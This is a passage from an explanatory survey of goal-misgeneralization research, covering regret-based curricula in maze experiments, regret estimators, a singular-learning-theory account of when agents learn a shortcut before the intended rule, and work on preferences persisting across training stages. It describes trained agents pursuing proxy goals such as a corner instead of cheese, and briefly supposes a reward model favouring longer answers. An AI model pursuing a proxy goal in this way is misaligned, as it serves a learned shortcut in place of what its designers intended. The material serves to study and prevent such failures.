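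ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust combination, largely avoiding misgeneralization in all three mazes at every positive α, including 0.00001. Level replay with *max-latest* was the weakest regret-based version in the general ranking. With each of the remaining versions, the mouse learned the shortcut when α was below some threshold.

In the failed runs, the mice could still navigate. They earned high returns in ordinary levels, and in the test levels of the corner maze they reached the corner more often as they reached the cheese less often. The low scores therefore result mainly from the mice pursuing the wrong goal.

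The team also found that the selection process chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, except in the keys and chests runs with *max-latest*. This supports the proposed explanation, in which selection increases the number of exceptions in training. But distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of the chosen levels as α fell, while in theory an ideal search would find the worst levels regardless of how rare they were.

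A search that relies on chance discoveries can't do this. At α = 0.00001, ACCEL would draw only about 16 levels from the distinguishing generator in a whole corner-maze run. The edits never move the cheese, so all the descendants of those levels have it in at most about 16 of the 168 squares outside the corner. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded at this share even though the mouse had practised with so few cheese positions, which suggests that the mouse learned to look for cheese in general.

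Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained mouse from each setting and moved the cheese through 122 positions in a single maze. Mice trained with more advanced methods and larger values of α generally reached the cheese in more positions. Some mice, though, missed it on particular squares while finding it elsewhere. An average over random levels can hide such failures, which is another reason not to treat a high score as proof that a mouse learned the intended rule.

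When the network received the dish in only one grid, like the cheese, all the methods were fairly robust even at small α. Additional copies of the dish made domain randomization much more likely to produce the shortcut but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The share of exceptions a learner needs therefore depends on how prominent the misleading feature is in the input, as well as on the task.

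### When the estimate misleads the search

In keys and chests, domain randomization did better than ACCEL with *max-latest*. The mouse rarely earns a high return by chance in a level with ten keys and three chests, because it has to find the few chests before time runs out. Its best return so far is therefore well below the highest possible return, which makes the estimated regret too low. Levels with many chests are more likely to have produced a high return by luck, so ACCEL selects them more often, even though they do not discourage collecting too many keys.

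According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, biased estimates harmed ACCEL more than they harmed level replay, and ACCEL's greater flexibility became a disadvantage. A likely reason is that ACCEL fills the store with edited copies of high-scoring levels, including those whose high scores come from bad estimates.

ACCEL also worked here with exact regret, but calculating it is laborious even for a toy problem. The program finds the shortest paths between all the objects, then tries 21,600 possible orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests, and keeps the best return. Few realistic tasks allow a comparable calculation.

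### Letting the edits move the cheese

The main experiments deliberately limited ACCEL's edits. In the original work by Parker-Holder and colleagues, the edits to a maze could move the goal as well as the walls, so an ordinary version of ACCEL might create distinguishing levels without being given any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three other kinds of edit to find out how much this matters:

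| Kind of edit | What happens to the cheese in the corner maze | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | stays where it is | strong if the generator supplies some exceptions |
| Constant | moves to a random square with probability α, otherwise to the corner | weaker than the main version |
| Binomial | stays in about 35% of copies, otherwise moves as in the constant version | between the two |
| Unrestricted | moves to a random square | finds distinguishing levels even at α = 0 |

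The constant version is weaker because copying a distinguishing level usually puts the cheese back in the corner. At α = 0.001, this happens in 999 out of 1,000 copies. In the main version, copies of a distinguishing level remain distinguishing unless new walls seal off the cheese.

Unrestricted edits prevented misgeneralization even when the generator always put the cheese in the corner. Moving the cheese one square out of the corner can raise a corner-seeking mouse's regret from 0 to nearly 1, which violates ACCEL's assumption that small edits change regret only slightly. The search still works because a single random move of the cheese usually produces a level that distinguishes seeking the cheese from seeking the corner.

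The success at α = 0 requires the designer to let edits move the cheese, though the designer doesn't need to suspect the corner in particular. But if the program always draws the cheese and the dish as one object, no edit can separate them, and measuring regret won't reveal the omission. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They assume that the designer can train in distinguishing levels once the search has found them, and suggest that other cases may need a different approach, such as letting the agent ask an expert in unfamiliar situations.

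They also confined the cheese in the exceptional levels to a square patch around the corner, but tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization gave low returns for every patch size. The regret-based methods again chose the exceptional levels more often, and in some cases this was enough to make the mouse seek cheese outside the patch too. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there misses cheese two squares away just as it misses cheese at the other end of the maze, so the search can find levels where the mouse fails even when the patch is small.

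### Longer training and harder levels

Training for longer helped domain randomization a little in the dish maze. With α = 0.001, it gradually stopped producing the shortcut after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem about average return, since more training should reduce the tolerance ε. At lower values of α, however, 1,500 million steps of domain randomization helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. At the speed reported for shorter runs, the longer training would take about five hours, compared with 80 minutes for the regret-based methods, so the extra play that regret estimates require does not explain the difference.

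Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the levels in which the mouse earned the least reward. This rule selects levels where the cheese is away from the corner, since a corner-seeking mouse earns nothing there, but it also selects mazes in which walls seal off the cheese. In most settings, about 80 per cent of the stored corner mazes were unsolvable, compared with 18 per cent of those from the non-distinguishing generator. The mice failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Selection by regret quickly removed unsolvable mazes from the store, because no policy can earn anything in them and regret is therefore zero for every mouse.

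They also prove that this objective, known as maximin expected value, permits goal misgeneralization. If the worst level allows only a low return, the agent has no incentive to earn more than that on any other level.

### If the reward is wrong in a rare level

Regret depends on the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this function correctly favours the intended goal in levels that distinguish it from a proxy goal, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those unusual levels.

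An error of this kind does more damage under regret-based selection than under uniform sampling. Suppose a faulty program gives a reward of 1 for touching a certain wall in one maze out of 100,000. Under domain randomization, the mouse would rarely encounter the fault. A regret-based search would treat the maze as one where the mouse misses an available reward, store it and train the mouse on it repeatedly, and ACCEL might produce copies with the same fault. *Max-latest* can have a similar problem with random rewards, because it keeps the highest return recorded, even if it was due to luck.

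In other cases, such as the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, nobody has decided what the reward should be. A regret-based method can't identify such a pair as important, because the regret of choosing the gem is undefined until the designer specifies the reward.

### Better estimates of regret

Most methods for estimating regret rely on the agent's critic. Jiang and colleagues describe two scores that later work has used widely. Positive value loss is

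(1/T) Σ max(A_t, 0),

where T is the length of the episode and A_t estimates how much better the episode went from step t onwards than the critic had predicted. As *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) puts it, the score captures cases in which returns exceed the critic's prediction. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, is

(1/T) Σ (R_max − V(s_t)),

where R_max is the highest return so far in that level and V(s_t) is the critic's prediction at step t.

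Both scores can miss high regret when the mouse seeks the corner and its critic is overconfident. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.9 in every maze, and the mouse has never reached the cheese in this one. The episode goes worse than predicted throughout, so positive value loss is zero. MaxMC is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, which puts the maze at the bottom of the ranking, although the true regret is nearly 1. This concern is realistic because the CoinRun agent's critic predicted high returns at the end wall with or without a coin. *Max-latest* is similar to MaxMC but subtracts actual returns instead of the critic's predictions, so it gives such a maze a score of zero.

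Critic-based scores also have trouble in tasks without a deliberate shortcut. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated robot on 2,500 navigation levels, spread evenly from those it always failed to those it always solved. MaxMC correlated slightly with the robot's success rate, so it tended to favour levels the robot could already solve. Positive value loss was also unreliable. The team suspect that the critic made poor predictions because the robot saw only a small part of its surroundings. Selecting levels by regret worked well where they could compute regret exactly. In the mouse experiments, ACCEL also did better with exact regret.

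Rutherford and colleagues recommend a different score, learnability, which is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of their findings, and *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats the warning that regret scores become noisy when rewards are rare.

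Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability, but its values for a corner-seeking mouse are easy to work out. The following table ignores the discount:

| Level | Success rate | True regret | *Max-latest* | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, easy route | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese in the corner, difficult route | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cheese elsewhere, occasionally found by accident | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 before the first success, then 0.9 | 0.09 |
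| Cheese elsewhere, never found | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability ranks the difficult corner maze above both mazes with cheese elsewhere, although the mouse needs those two to learn the intended rule. *Max-latest* correctly ranks a maze where the mouse occasionally finds the cheese by accident, but only after the first success. Both scores rate a maze where the mouse never finds the cheese the same as an unsolvable one.

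Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They point out that MaxMC needs at least one high return, which is unlikely in the hardest levels, and that positive value loss gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than the critic predicted, although in hard levels it usually does worse. Their score, maximised negative advantage, measures these shortfalls by comparing the critic's highest estimate over a stretch of an episode, counting rewards already earned, with what the agent had at the end of that stretch.

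They tested it in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal and the agent must first fetch a key. Random generation rarely produces a maze that requires the key. Level replay did very poorly with MaxMC or positive value loss, but with the new score it did better than the other existing methods, including one based on learnability. A trained generator that builds the maze while the agent explores it did better still, especially in larger mazes, but training took about four times as long. Unlike the rare mazes in the corner experiment, which require a different goal, the rare mazes here require an additional skill.

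The new score should work well for a mouse that confidently seeks the corner, because its critic predicts a reward that never arrives. But the critic would overestimate the reward just as much in an unsolvable maze, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any maze the mouse has never solved. This also excludes solvable mazes in which the mouse has never reached the cheese, so the search still depends on the mouse first reaching it by accident.

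Yuan and colleagues make a trial update on each new level and score the level by the squared size of the change in the network's weights, so they don't need to estimate the best return. In their MiniGrid mazes, this gave a typical test score of 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the best earlier method. With PPO, a level where the return was lower than the critic predicted could change the weights substantially even if the mouse never found the cheese, so this method might give high scores to some levels that the others miss. It might also favour unsolvable mazes as long as the critic predicted a reward in them.

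Another option is to train a network to predict regret. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) does this for board positions and reports that most positions have almost no regret, so the network gets few examples of the high-regret positions it is supposed to find. The same problem would arise in the corner maze. The proposed solution is to train the network mainly to rank positions by regret, which is easier than predicting exact values.

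A second agent can also provide the best achievable return, and *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways to do this. PAIRED, which introduced regret-based environment design in 2020, trains an opponent alongside the main agent and uses the difference between their returns as the regret. If both mice have learned to go to the corner, both miss cheese placed elsewhere, and the estimated regret is zero. FARR, from 2022, trains a new policy with PPO on each level it evaluates. A mouse trained only in a maze with the cheese elsewhere has no reason to prefer the corner, so this comparison would reveal the shortcut. However, it requires a separate training run for every level.

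## The order in which the shortcut and the intended rule are learned, 2026

In the dish maze, a mouse trained by domain randomization with one distinguishing level in a thousand followed the shortcut for 200 million steps, then gradually stopped. Whether such a mouse has "learned the shortcut" therefore depends on when in training it is tested. Elliott and colleagues studied this timing in a simpler version of the corner maze, in a paper first released in January 2026 and revised in November. They recorded which rule the mouse followed at each point in training and tested a theory of why it learns the shortcut first.

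### A grid small enough to check completely

The experiment uses the open 11×11 grid introduced earlier. The cheese is in the top left corner except in a fraction α of levels, where it is placed at random. The mouse earns a discounted reward of 1 if it reaches the cheese within 64 moves.

The network resembles the one in the 2025 experiments. It has 15 convolutional layers and, judging by the published layer sizes, about 200,000 weights. Training uses REINFORCE without a baseline, so only successful episodes change the weights. Each update averages over 9,600 episodes. A full run has 8,138 updates, or five billion moves, and takes about three hours on one graphics processor.

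There are only 14,520 ways to place a mouse and a piece of cheese on this grid. Elliott and colleagues can therefore list the probability of every move in every situation and calculate the regret exactly, rather than estimate it from a sample of test levels.

### From drifting to seeking the cheese

At the start of training, the mouse moves at random. After that, its behaviour usually matches one of four policies. Randomly placed cheese can be on any of 120 squares, and the last column gives the average number of these squares on which the mouse would find it.

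| Policy | Behaviour | Squares on which it finds the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting | moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 10 |
| Plain shortcut | takes a shortest route to the corner | 10 |
| Collecting shortcut | takes a shortest route to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 35 |
| Intended rule | takes a shortest route to the cheese | 120 |

A drifting mouse always ends up in the corner, but it wastes moves by walking into the outer wall. From the centre of the grid it needs about 12.5 moves on average instead of 10.

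The mouse switches between these policies abruptly. Its regret stays nearly constant for a long time while it drifts, drops quickly when it switches to the collecting shortcut, stays constant again, and drops once more when it starts to seek the cheese everywhere. In one run with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the mouse was still following the collecting shortcut and running to the corner after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes, even though most of its training levels had randomly placed cheese.

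To detect the stages automatically, Elliott and colleagues measure how far the mouse's move probabilities are from those of each policy and accept a match within 15 per cent of the greatest possible distance. Stricter cut-offs, down to about 8 per cent, increased the measured time between drifting and the collecting shortcut by up to 43 per cent and changed the time from the shortcut to the intended rule by no more than a quarter.

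A few runs passed through another policy, in which the mouse never moves right but otherwise goes straight to the cheese, so a mouse can learn half of the intended rule at a time. This policy finds the cheese whenever the cheese is in the mouse's column or further left, which covers an average of 65 of the 120 squares.

### How the goal distribution changes the sequence

With α = 0, the mouse learns to go to the corner and keeps going there even when the cheese is elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues base this on the earlier corner-maze experiments. With α = 1, no square is special, so the mouse has no reason to favour the corner at any stage of learning.

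Between these extremes, the team trained mice with α at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and discount factors of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, using about 25 random seeds for each of the twelve combinations. All the mice began to drift very early, at about the same time whatever the settings. The time until the collecting shortcut varied much more, and a simple equation fits it well:

updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ).

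This accounts for 99 per cent of the variation and is never off by more than about 9 per cent. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, it gives about 990 updates. Raising γ to 0.99 would add another 755.

On corner levels, the collecting shortcut is better than drifting only because it is faster, and speed matters less when γ is close to 1. On average, drifting loses about 0.07 of the reward on these levels at γ = 0.98 and about 0.04 at γ = 0.99.

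In some settings, the mouse went from drifting to the intended rule without learning the shortcut. This happened in every run with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, and in some runs with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7. So the mouse does not have to learn the shortcut before the intended rule, even when the cheese is in the corner in three or four levels out of ten.

### A learner that weighs regret against complexity

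Elliott and colleagues explain the stages with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and revises all of these probabilities as episodes come in, rather than moving from one network to another in small steps.

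In ordinary Bayesian statistics, a setting gains probability if it predicted the data well. A mouse has no correct answers to predict, only rewards. Elliott and colleagues therefore borrow a principle from control theory, in which probability falls exponentially with cost, and use regret as the cost. After n episodes, the probability of the weights w is proportional to

φ(w) exp(−n Gₙ(w)),

where φ(w) is their probability before any episodes and Gₙ(w) is the regret of w, estimated from the episodes.

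The recorded episodes may come from mice with weights other than w. To correct for this, the estimate multiplies each episode's shortfall by the probability that a mouse with weights w would make the same moves, divided by the probability that the recorded mouse would. For example, an episode might have two moves, each of which the recorded mouse chose with probability 0.5. If a mouse with weights w would choose each with probability 0.9, the episode's shortfall is multiplied by 0.81/0.25 = 3.24. The environment's transition probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the correction can be computed without knowing them.

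To compare two rules, one adds up the probability of all the weights near each of them. The negative logarithm of this sum (before scaling the total to 1) is the free energy, and a lower free energy means a larger share of the probability. For large n, leaving out smaller terms, it is

F ≈ nG + λ log n.

Here G is the regret of the rule, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a measure of neural network complexity.

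### What the coefficient measures

The coefficient describes how much room there is around a solution. Take all the nearby settings of the weights whose regret is within c of the minimum, and call their volume V(c). As c shrinks, so does the volume, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives the relation as

V(c) ~ c^λ.

For example, if a network has a single weight w and its regret is w², the settings whose regret is within c of the minimum lie between −√c and √c, so their volume is proportional to c^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the regret is w⁴ instead, the volume is proportional to c^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. With c = 0.0001, the range is 0.02 wide for w² and 0.2 wide for w⁴. The second solution tolerates larger errors in its weight and counts as simpler.

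When n is large, only weights within about 1/n of the minimum keep much probability. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n, the complexity term in the free energy.

In a classical statistical model with d parameters, each of which affects the result separately, λ is d/2. For 200,000 weights, that would be 100,000. Neural networks have a much lower λ because many of their weights can change, alone or in combination, without changing what the network does.

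Nobody can compute λ exactly for a network of this size, so Elliott and colleagues estimate it with five walks through the space of possible weights, each starting from the trained network and lasting 6,000 steps. Each step combines a small move towards lower regret, random noise and a pull back towards the starting weights. The estimate is the average increase in regret multiplied by a constant, here 1,000. Estimating λ at one point in training takes five hours of processor time, longer than the training run itself.

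For 25 mice trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the average estimates were:

| Stage | Local learning coefficient | Spread between estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting | about 30 | 6 |
| Collecting shortcut | about 126 | 46 |
| Intended rule | about 328 | 85 |

During training, the regret falls in steps, and the coefficient rises at the same moments. Elliott and colleagues call this "opposing staircases".

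The coefficient and the regret change together, but the coefficient does not appear to be a linear function of the regret. In the 23 runs that went through all three stages, its change per unit of regret differed between the two transitions (p = 0.0001). A curved relationship is still possible. Better evidence that the coefficient measures more than regret is that it slowly falls in the second half of the two later stages, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changes. This suggests that training finds simpler ways to carry out the same rule. The overall size of the weights, a cruder measure, rises steadily throughout, without steps.

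The order of the three numbers is more trustworthy than their size. Dividing 328 by the constant of 1,000 gives an average increase in regret of 0.33 along the walks. The collecting shortcut has a regret of about 0.37 at these settings, so the wandering networks were nearly as bad as a mouse following the shortcut, whereas the definition involves only tiny disturbances. In the January version of the paper, with α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975, the estimates were 31, 107 and 562, which have the same order but a much higher last number.

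### The crossover

Suppose the shortcut has a regret that is δG higher than that of the intended rule, and a coefficient that is δλ lower. The intended rule saves n δG in free energy and costs δλ log n. The two amounts are equal at the number of episodes n* for which

n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

The learner gives the shortcut more probability than the intended rule when n is below n*, and less when n is above it. The preference switches because n grows faster than log n, so any difference in regret eventually outweighs the difference in complexity.

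The estimates for the grid give δλ = 203. With an illustrative δG of 0.05, the right-hand side is 4,060 and n* is about 43,000. With a δG of 0.005, it is 40,600 and n* is about 535,000. Dividing the regret difference by ten multiplies the number of episodes by a little more than twelve.

The formula also accounts for the sudden transitions. At n* = 43,000 the two rules are equally probable. Each further episode adds about 0.045 to the difference in free energy so, ignoring random variation in the episodes, the intended rule is about 90 times as probable as the shortcut after 100 more episodes.

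As in the earlier calculation of a shortcut's cost, δG is proportional to α, because both rules take a shortest route to the cheese on corner levels. If g is the shortcut's average regret on levels with random cheese, then

δG = αg.

Because the grid has no inner walls, g can be calculated exactly, and at γ = 0.98 it is 0.62. The two illustrative values of δG therefore correspond to random-goal shares of about 8 and 0.8 per cent:

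| Random-goal share α | δG | Crossover n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 4,600 |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 43,000 |
| 0.008 | 0.005 | 535,000 |
| 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 6.4 million |
| 0 | 0 | never |

The mice therefore use the shortcut for longer when random goals are rarer. All of this is derived from the formula rather than measured. It assumes that δλ stays at 203 for every α, but that estimate comes from mice trained with α = 0.6, and Elliott and colleagues report no timings below α = 0.4. One result in the first version of their paper is consistent with the derivation. Some mice trained with α = 0.47 and γ = 0.99 had still not learned the intended rule when their runs ended at five billion moves.

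At α = 0, the two rules have the same regret and differ only in the complexity term. The learner therefore favours the shortcut at every n, and more corner levels increase the shortcut's advantage. The relevant coefficients here are those for corner levels alone. In the January version, Elliott and colleagues estimated these for mice trained with a mixture of goals as about 103 for the collecting shortcut and 246 for the intended rule.

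The corner-only estimates might also allow an experimenter to detect a change of rule without any distinguishing levels, because two mice that behave identically on every level in the sample can have different coefficients. The transition is often visible in the corner-only curves of individual runs. But the estimates for the intended rule had a spread of 149 around an average of 246, so a single estimate would not reliably identify a mouse's rule.

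### Which mice skip the shortcut

The skipped stages provide a test of the formula that doesn't depend on how n relates to training time. For the collecting shortcut to be the most probable policy at some point, it has to overtake drifting before the intended rule overtakes it. According to the formula, this requires that

(regret still to be saved) / (regret already saved) < (complexity still to be added) / (complexity already added),

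where "already" refers to the change from drifting to the shortcut and "still" to the change from the shortcut to the intended rule.

The left side can be worked out for all twelve combinations from the geometry of the grid:

| α | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 (skipped) |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 (sometimes skipped) | 3.1 (skipped) |

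The three combinations in which Elliott and colleagues report skipping have the three highest values. This is good evidence that the trade-off in the formula is related to what the mice learned.

However, the estimated coefficients put the limit in the wrong place. The right side is 203/96, or about 2.1, so nearly all the mice should have skipped the shortcut, but skipping started at about 2.9. The January estimates would put the limit at 6, so no mouse should have skipped it. An error of this size is unsurprising because the coefficients are so uncertain.

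### Where the formula fails as a clock

The formula does much worse at predicting when a transition happens. For α = 0.6 it predicts the crossover to the intended rule at 4,600 episodes, which is less than half the episodes in a single update. The mouse in the example run was still following the shortcut after more than 4,000 times as many episodes. Elliott and colleagues assume only that n is related to the number of training episodes, not that the two are equal, and the full theory contains a constant that scales the regret and could absorb a fixed factor between them. The n* values in the tables are therefore useful for comparing values of α, but not for planning a training run.

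A fixed factor can't correct the formula's timing for the earlier transition, from drifting to the collecting shortcut. That transition saves about 0.07 of the reward on corner levels and 0.19 on random ones, because the mouse collects more of the random cheese. More random levels should therefore make the transition happen earlier. By the formula, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 at γ = 0.98 reduces n* by about a quarter, but in the experiment the number of updates before the transition rose by about a quarter, from 850 to 1,056 according to the fitted equation.

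A likely reason is that plain REINFORCE learns only from episodes that earn a reward. A drifting mouse reaches the cheese on almost every corner level but on only one random level in twelve, so it earns a reward in about 63 per cent of episodes at α = 0.4 and only 36 per cent at α = 0.7. The idealized learner considers every possible policy at once, so it doesn't have to find the better one by chance.

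The learning algorithm evidently matters a great deal. In the 2025 walled corner maze, PPO with uniform sampling needed randomly placed cheese in about 10 per cent of levels, and learned to seek it within 200 million steps. In the example run, on a grid without obstacles, the cheese was randomly placed in 60 per cent of levels, but the mouse still ran to the corner after 1.2 billion steps. The differences between the two setups include PPO's critic, the size of the updates and the discount factor. The free-energy formula has no term for the critic or the update size.

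### From the idealized learner to a trained network

Elliott and colleagues prove that the free-energy formula holds for their Bayesian learner, but leave open how it relates to gradient descent. Gradient descent changes one network a little at a time, so it can get stuck near a rule that the Bayesian learner would have abandoned. It can reach another rule only if the loss falls, or barely rises, along the way.

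The proof is also less complete for the shortcut than for the intended rule. For an optimal policy such as the intended rule, in an environment with deterministic transitions, the required conditions follow from the setting, given some technical assumptions. A shortcut with positive regret can at best be a local minimum, a point that no small change of the weights improves. For such a shortcut, the team has to assume that random errors in the regret estimate shrink quickly enough as the weights approach the minimum. If gradient descent can follow a downhill path from the shortcut to the intended rule, the shortcut isn't a local minimum, and its coefficient is not strictly defined.

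The theory changes how one might interpret an unfinished training run. Elliott and colleagues argue that a mouse with some remaining regret may have a good version of a simpler rule, whose low complexity keeps the intended rule from appearing. The usual view is that the mouse has a rough version of the intended rule, which more training will refine. Elliott and colleagues extend their argument by analogy to language models, where a reward model trained on human preferences might learn to score longer answers higher because that is simpler than judging quality. They did not test this.

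Inner walls could change the numbers considerably. On the open grid, the mouse can reach the corner just by moving up and left. In a maze, both rules require navigating around walls, and a network that can already plan a route to the corner might need only a small addition to plan one to the cheese. The difference in complexity could then be much smaller than 203. Walls also reduce the amount of cheese that a corner-seeking mouse collects on its way, which raises the regret of the shortcut. Both changes would make the crossover come earlier, but the network also has a harder task to learn before either rule earns much reward. Elliott and colleagues suggest extending the experiment to mazes, where the coefficient might also help predict how a mouse will behave on levels unlike those it trained on.

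## Goals that change between training stages, 2026

Elliott and colleagues kept the goal distribution fixed and watched the mouse change its rule. In a May 2026 paper, Brown and Young changed the goal halfway through training and measured how much of the first goal the agent retained. They also built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on.

### One object at a time

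Each level is an 8×8 grid in which every cell is a wall with probability 0.2. The generator discards mazes with unreachable cells and places the agent and one object on random free cells, so the agent cannot use position as a shortcut. The object is black, red or blue and is shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which makes twelve possible goals.

Each training stage lasted 3 million steps, and the goal looked the same throughout, so its colour and shape predicted the reward equally well. Some agents trained for one stage, while others continued into a second with the same network, usually with a different goal. For 108 of the 298 agents, the goal was the only object in the maze during training. The other 190 also encountered a distractor, a second object that brought no reward.

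For the tests, Brown and Young added one colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that no agent had seen. This gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, about 8.2 million episodes in all. An episode ended when the agent reached either object or after 200 steps.

### Coherent preferences

An agent trained on red crosses might choose between a blue ring and a green plus more or less arbitrarily. Brown and Young checked this with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Each object gets one score V per agent, and the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

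1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An object rated 400 points higher than another should win ten times out of eleven. "No object" is also a competitor, with a score of zero, so the agent usually leaves objects with negative scores alone.

The team fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. A single ranking therefore describes most of an agent's choices, including those involving objects it never encountered in training.

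An earlier paper by Dorn, Alex and Krueger, *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, reported that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, and that their choice was often inexplicable. That contrasts with the result above, but the two are compatible because Elo scores describe choices averaged over 100 mazes. An agent that chooses the red object in 70 of them has a stable preference, even if its choices in the other 30 can't be explained.

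### What the first goal leaves behind

Brown and Young measure the effect of a single feature by averaging the scores of all objects that have it. Shape usually mattered more than colour in agents with one training stage. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and showed little preference for diamonds.

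Preferences learned in the first stage persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also came to prefer crosses. To check that the first stage was responsible, the team compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal, such as blue instead of black. Features of the first goal ended with much higher scores than in these controls, whether or not the two goals shared another feature.

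When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more, and the new feature less, than it would have without the first stage. An agent that trained on a red object of another shape before the red cross ended up valuing red more, and crosses much less, than an agent that trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages therefore matters when the goals share a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when they don't.

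The training curves suggest why. Reward usually drops when the goal changes and then recovers quickly, but in some runs it doesn't drop, because the agent already pursues a feature of the new goal. An agent that goes to anything red collects the red cross from the first episode, so learning about crosses would add little reward. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and then gets food after the light and a tone together, it learns little about the tone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a version in classifiers, where a feature that the network learns quickly removes most of the training signal for the others.

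Brown and Young also relate their results to loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes some of this loss to overfitting to an agent's first experiences. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that later research has moved towards causes that can be measured in the network, such as neurons that stop responding. But Brown and Young's agents recovered their reward quickly, which shows that they could still learn to reach a new goal. A network can keep an old preference without any such damage if nothing in the second stage discourages it, as in Brown and Young's model.

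### Training as projection

The model, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An object's value is

v = φ · S w,

where φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the object's colour and shape. S is the saliency matrix, which determines how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much learning about one affects another. If S is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, an object's value is just the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.

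When the agent can choose between objects A and B, the model gives the probability of reaching A as

exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1).

The 1 stands for reaching neither. With a single object in the maze, the probability p of reaching it is exp(v) / (exp(v) + 1).

The model simulates each training stage by changing w in small steps that increase

J = p + τ h(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

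The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is an entropy bonus, which is largest when p is one half and keeps the agent from becoming completely certain. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 − τv, so the goal's value v rises until it reaches the target value, 1/τ.

All the steps within a stage change w in the same direction, Sᵀφ. If training continues until the value reaches its target, the result is

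w_new = w_old + (1/τ − v_old) / |Sᵀφ|² × Sᵀφ.

The settings of w that give the goal its target value form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line in a plane. The formula projects w onto this hyperplane, moving it to the nearest point. A second stage projects the result onto another hyperplane. The formula is an approximation because the simulation takes only 100 steps per stage.

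An example with the identity matrix, initial values of zero and a target of 4 shows how an old goal persists. In the first stage the goal is a red cross. Its value has to rise from 0 to 4, and its two features share the increase equally, so red and cross each gain 2. In the second stage the goal is a red ring. It already has a value of 2 because it is red, so red and ring each gain only 1. The agent now values red at 3, cross at 2 and ring at 1, so it values the red cross at 5 and its current goal at 4.

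| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Both goals in the same stage | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 4 |

If a maze contained both objects, the agent in the third row would go to the red cross with a probability of 73 per cent and to the red ring with a probability of 27 per cent. This preference would not affect its training reward, because the second stage has no crosses. More training on the red ring would not change the preference, since the ring has already reached its target value.

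The example reproduces the main findings. The value of cross persists, red grows from 2 to 3, and ring reaches only 1 instead of the 2 it would have reached without the first stage. If the second goal were a blue ring, all four features would end at 2 in either order, which is consistent with the finding that order has no strong effect when goals share no features.

### What the fitted matrix contains

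The actual matrix S is not the identity. Brown and Young fit 57 parameters to the behaviour of all 298 agents: 55 entries of S, τ and a common starting value for w. The fitted τ is 0.698. This makes the target value about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching a lone goal 81 per cent of the time.

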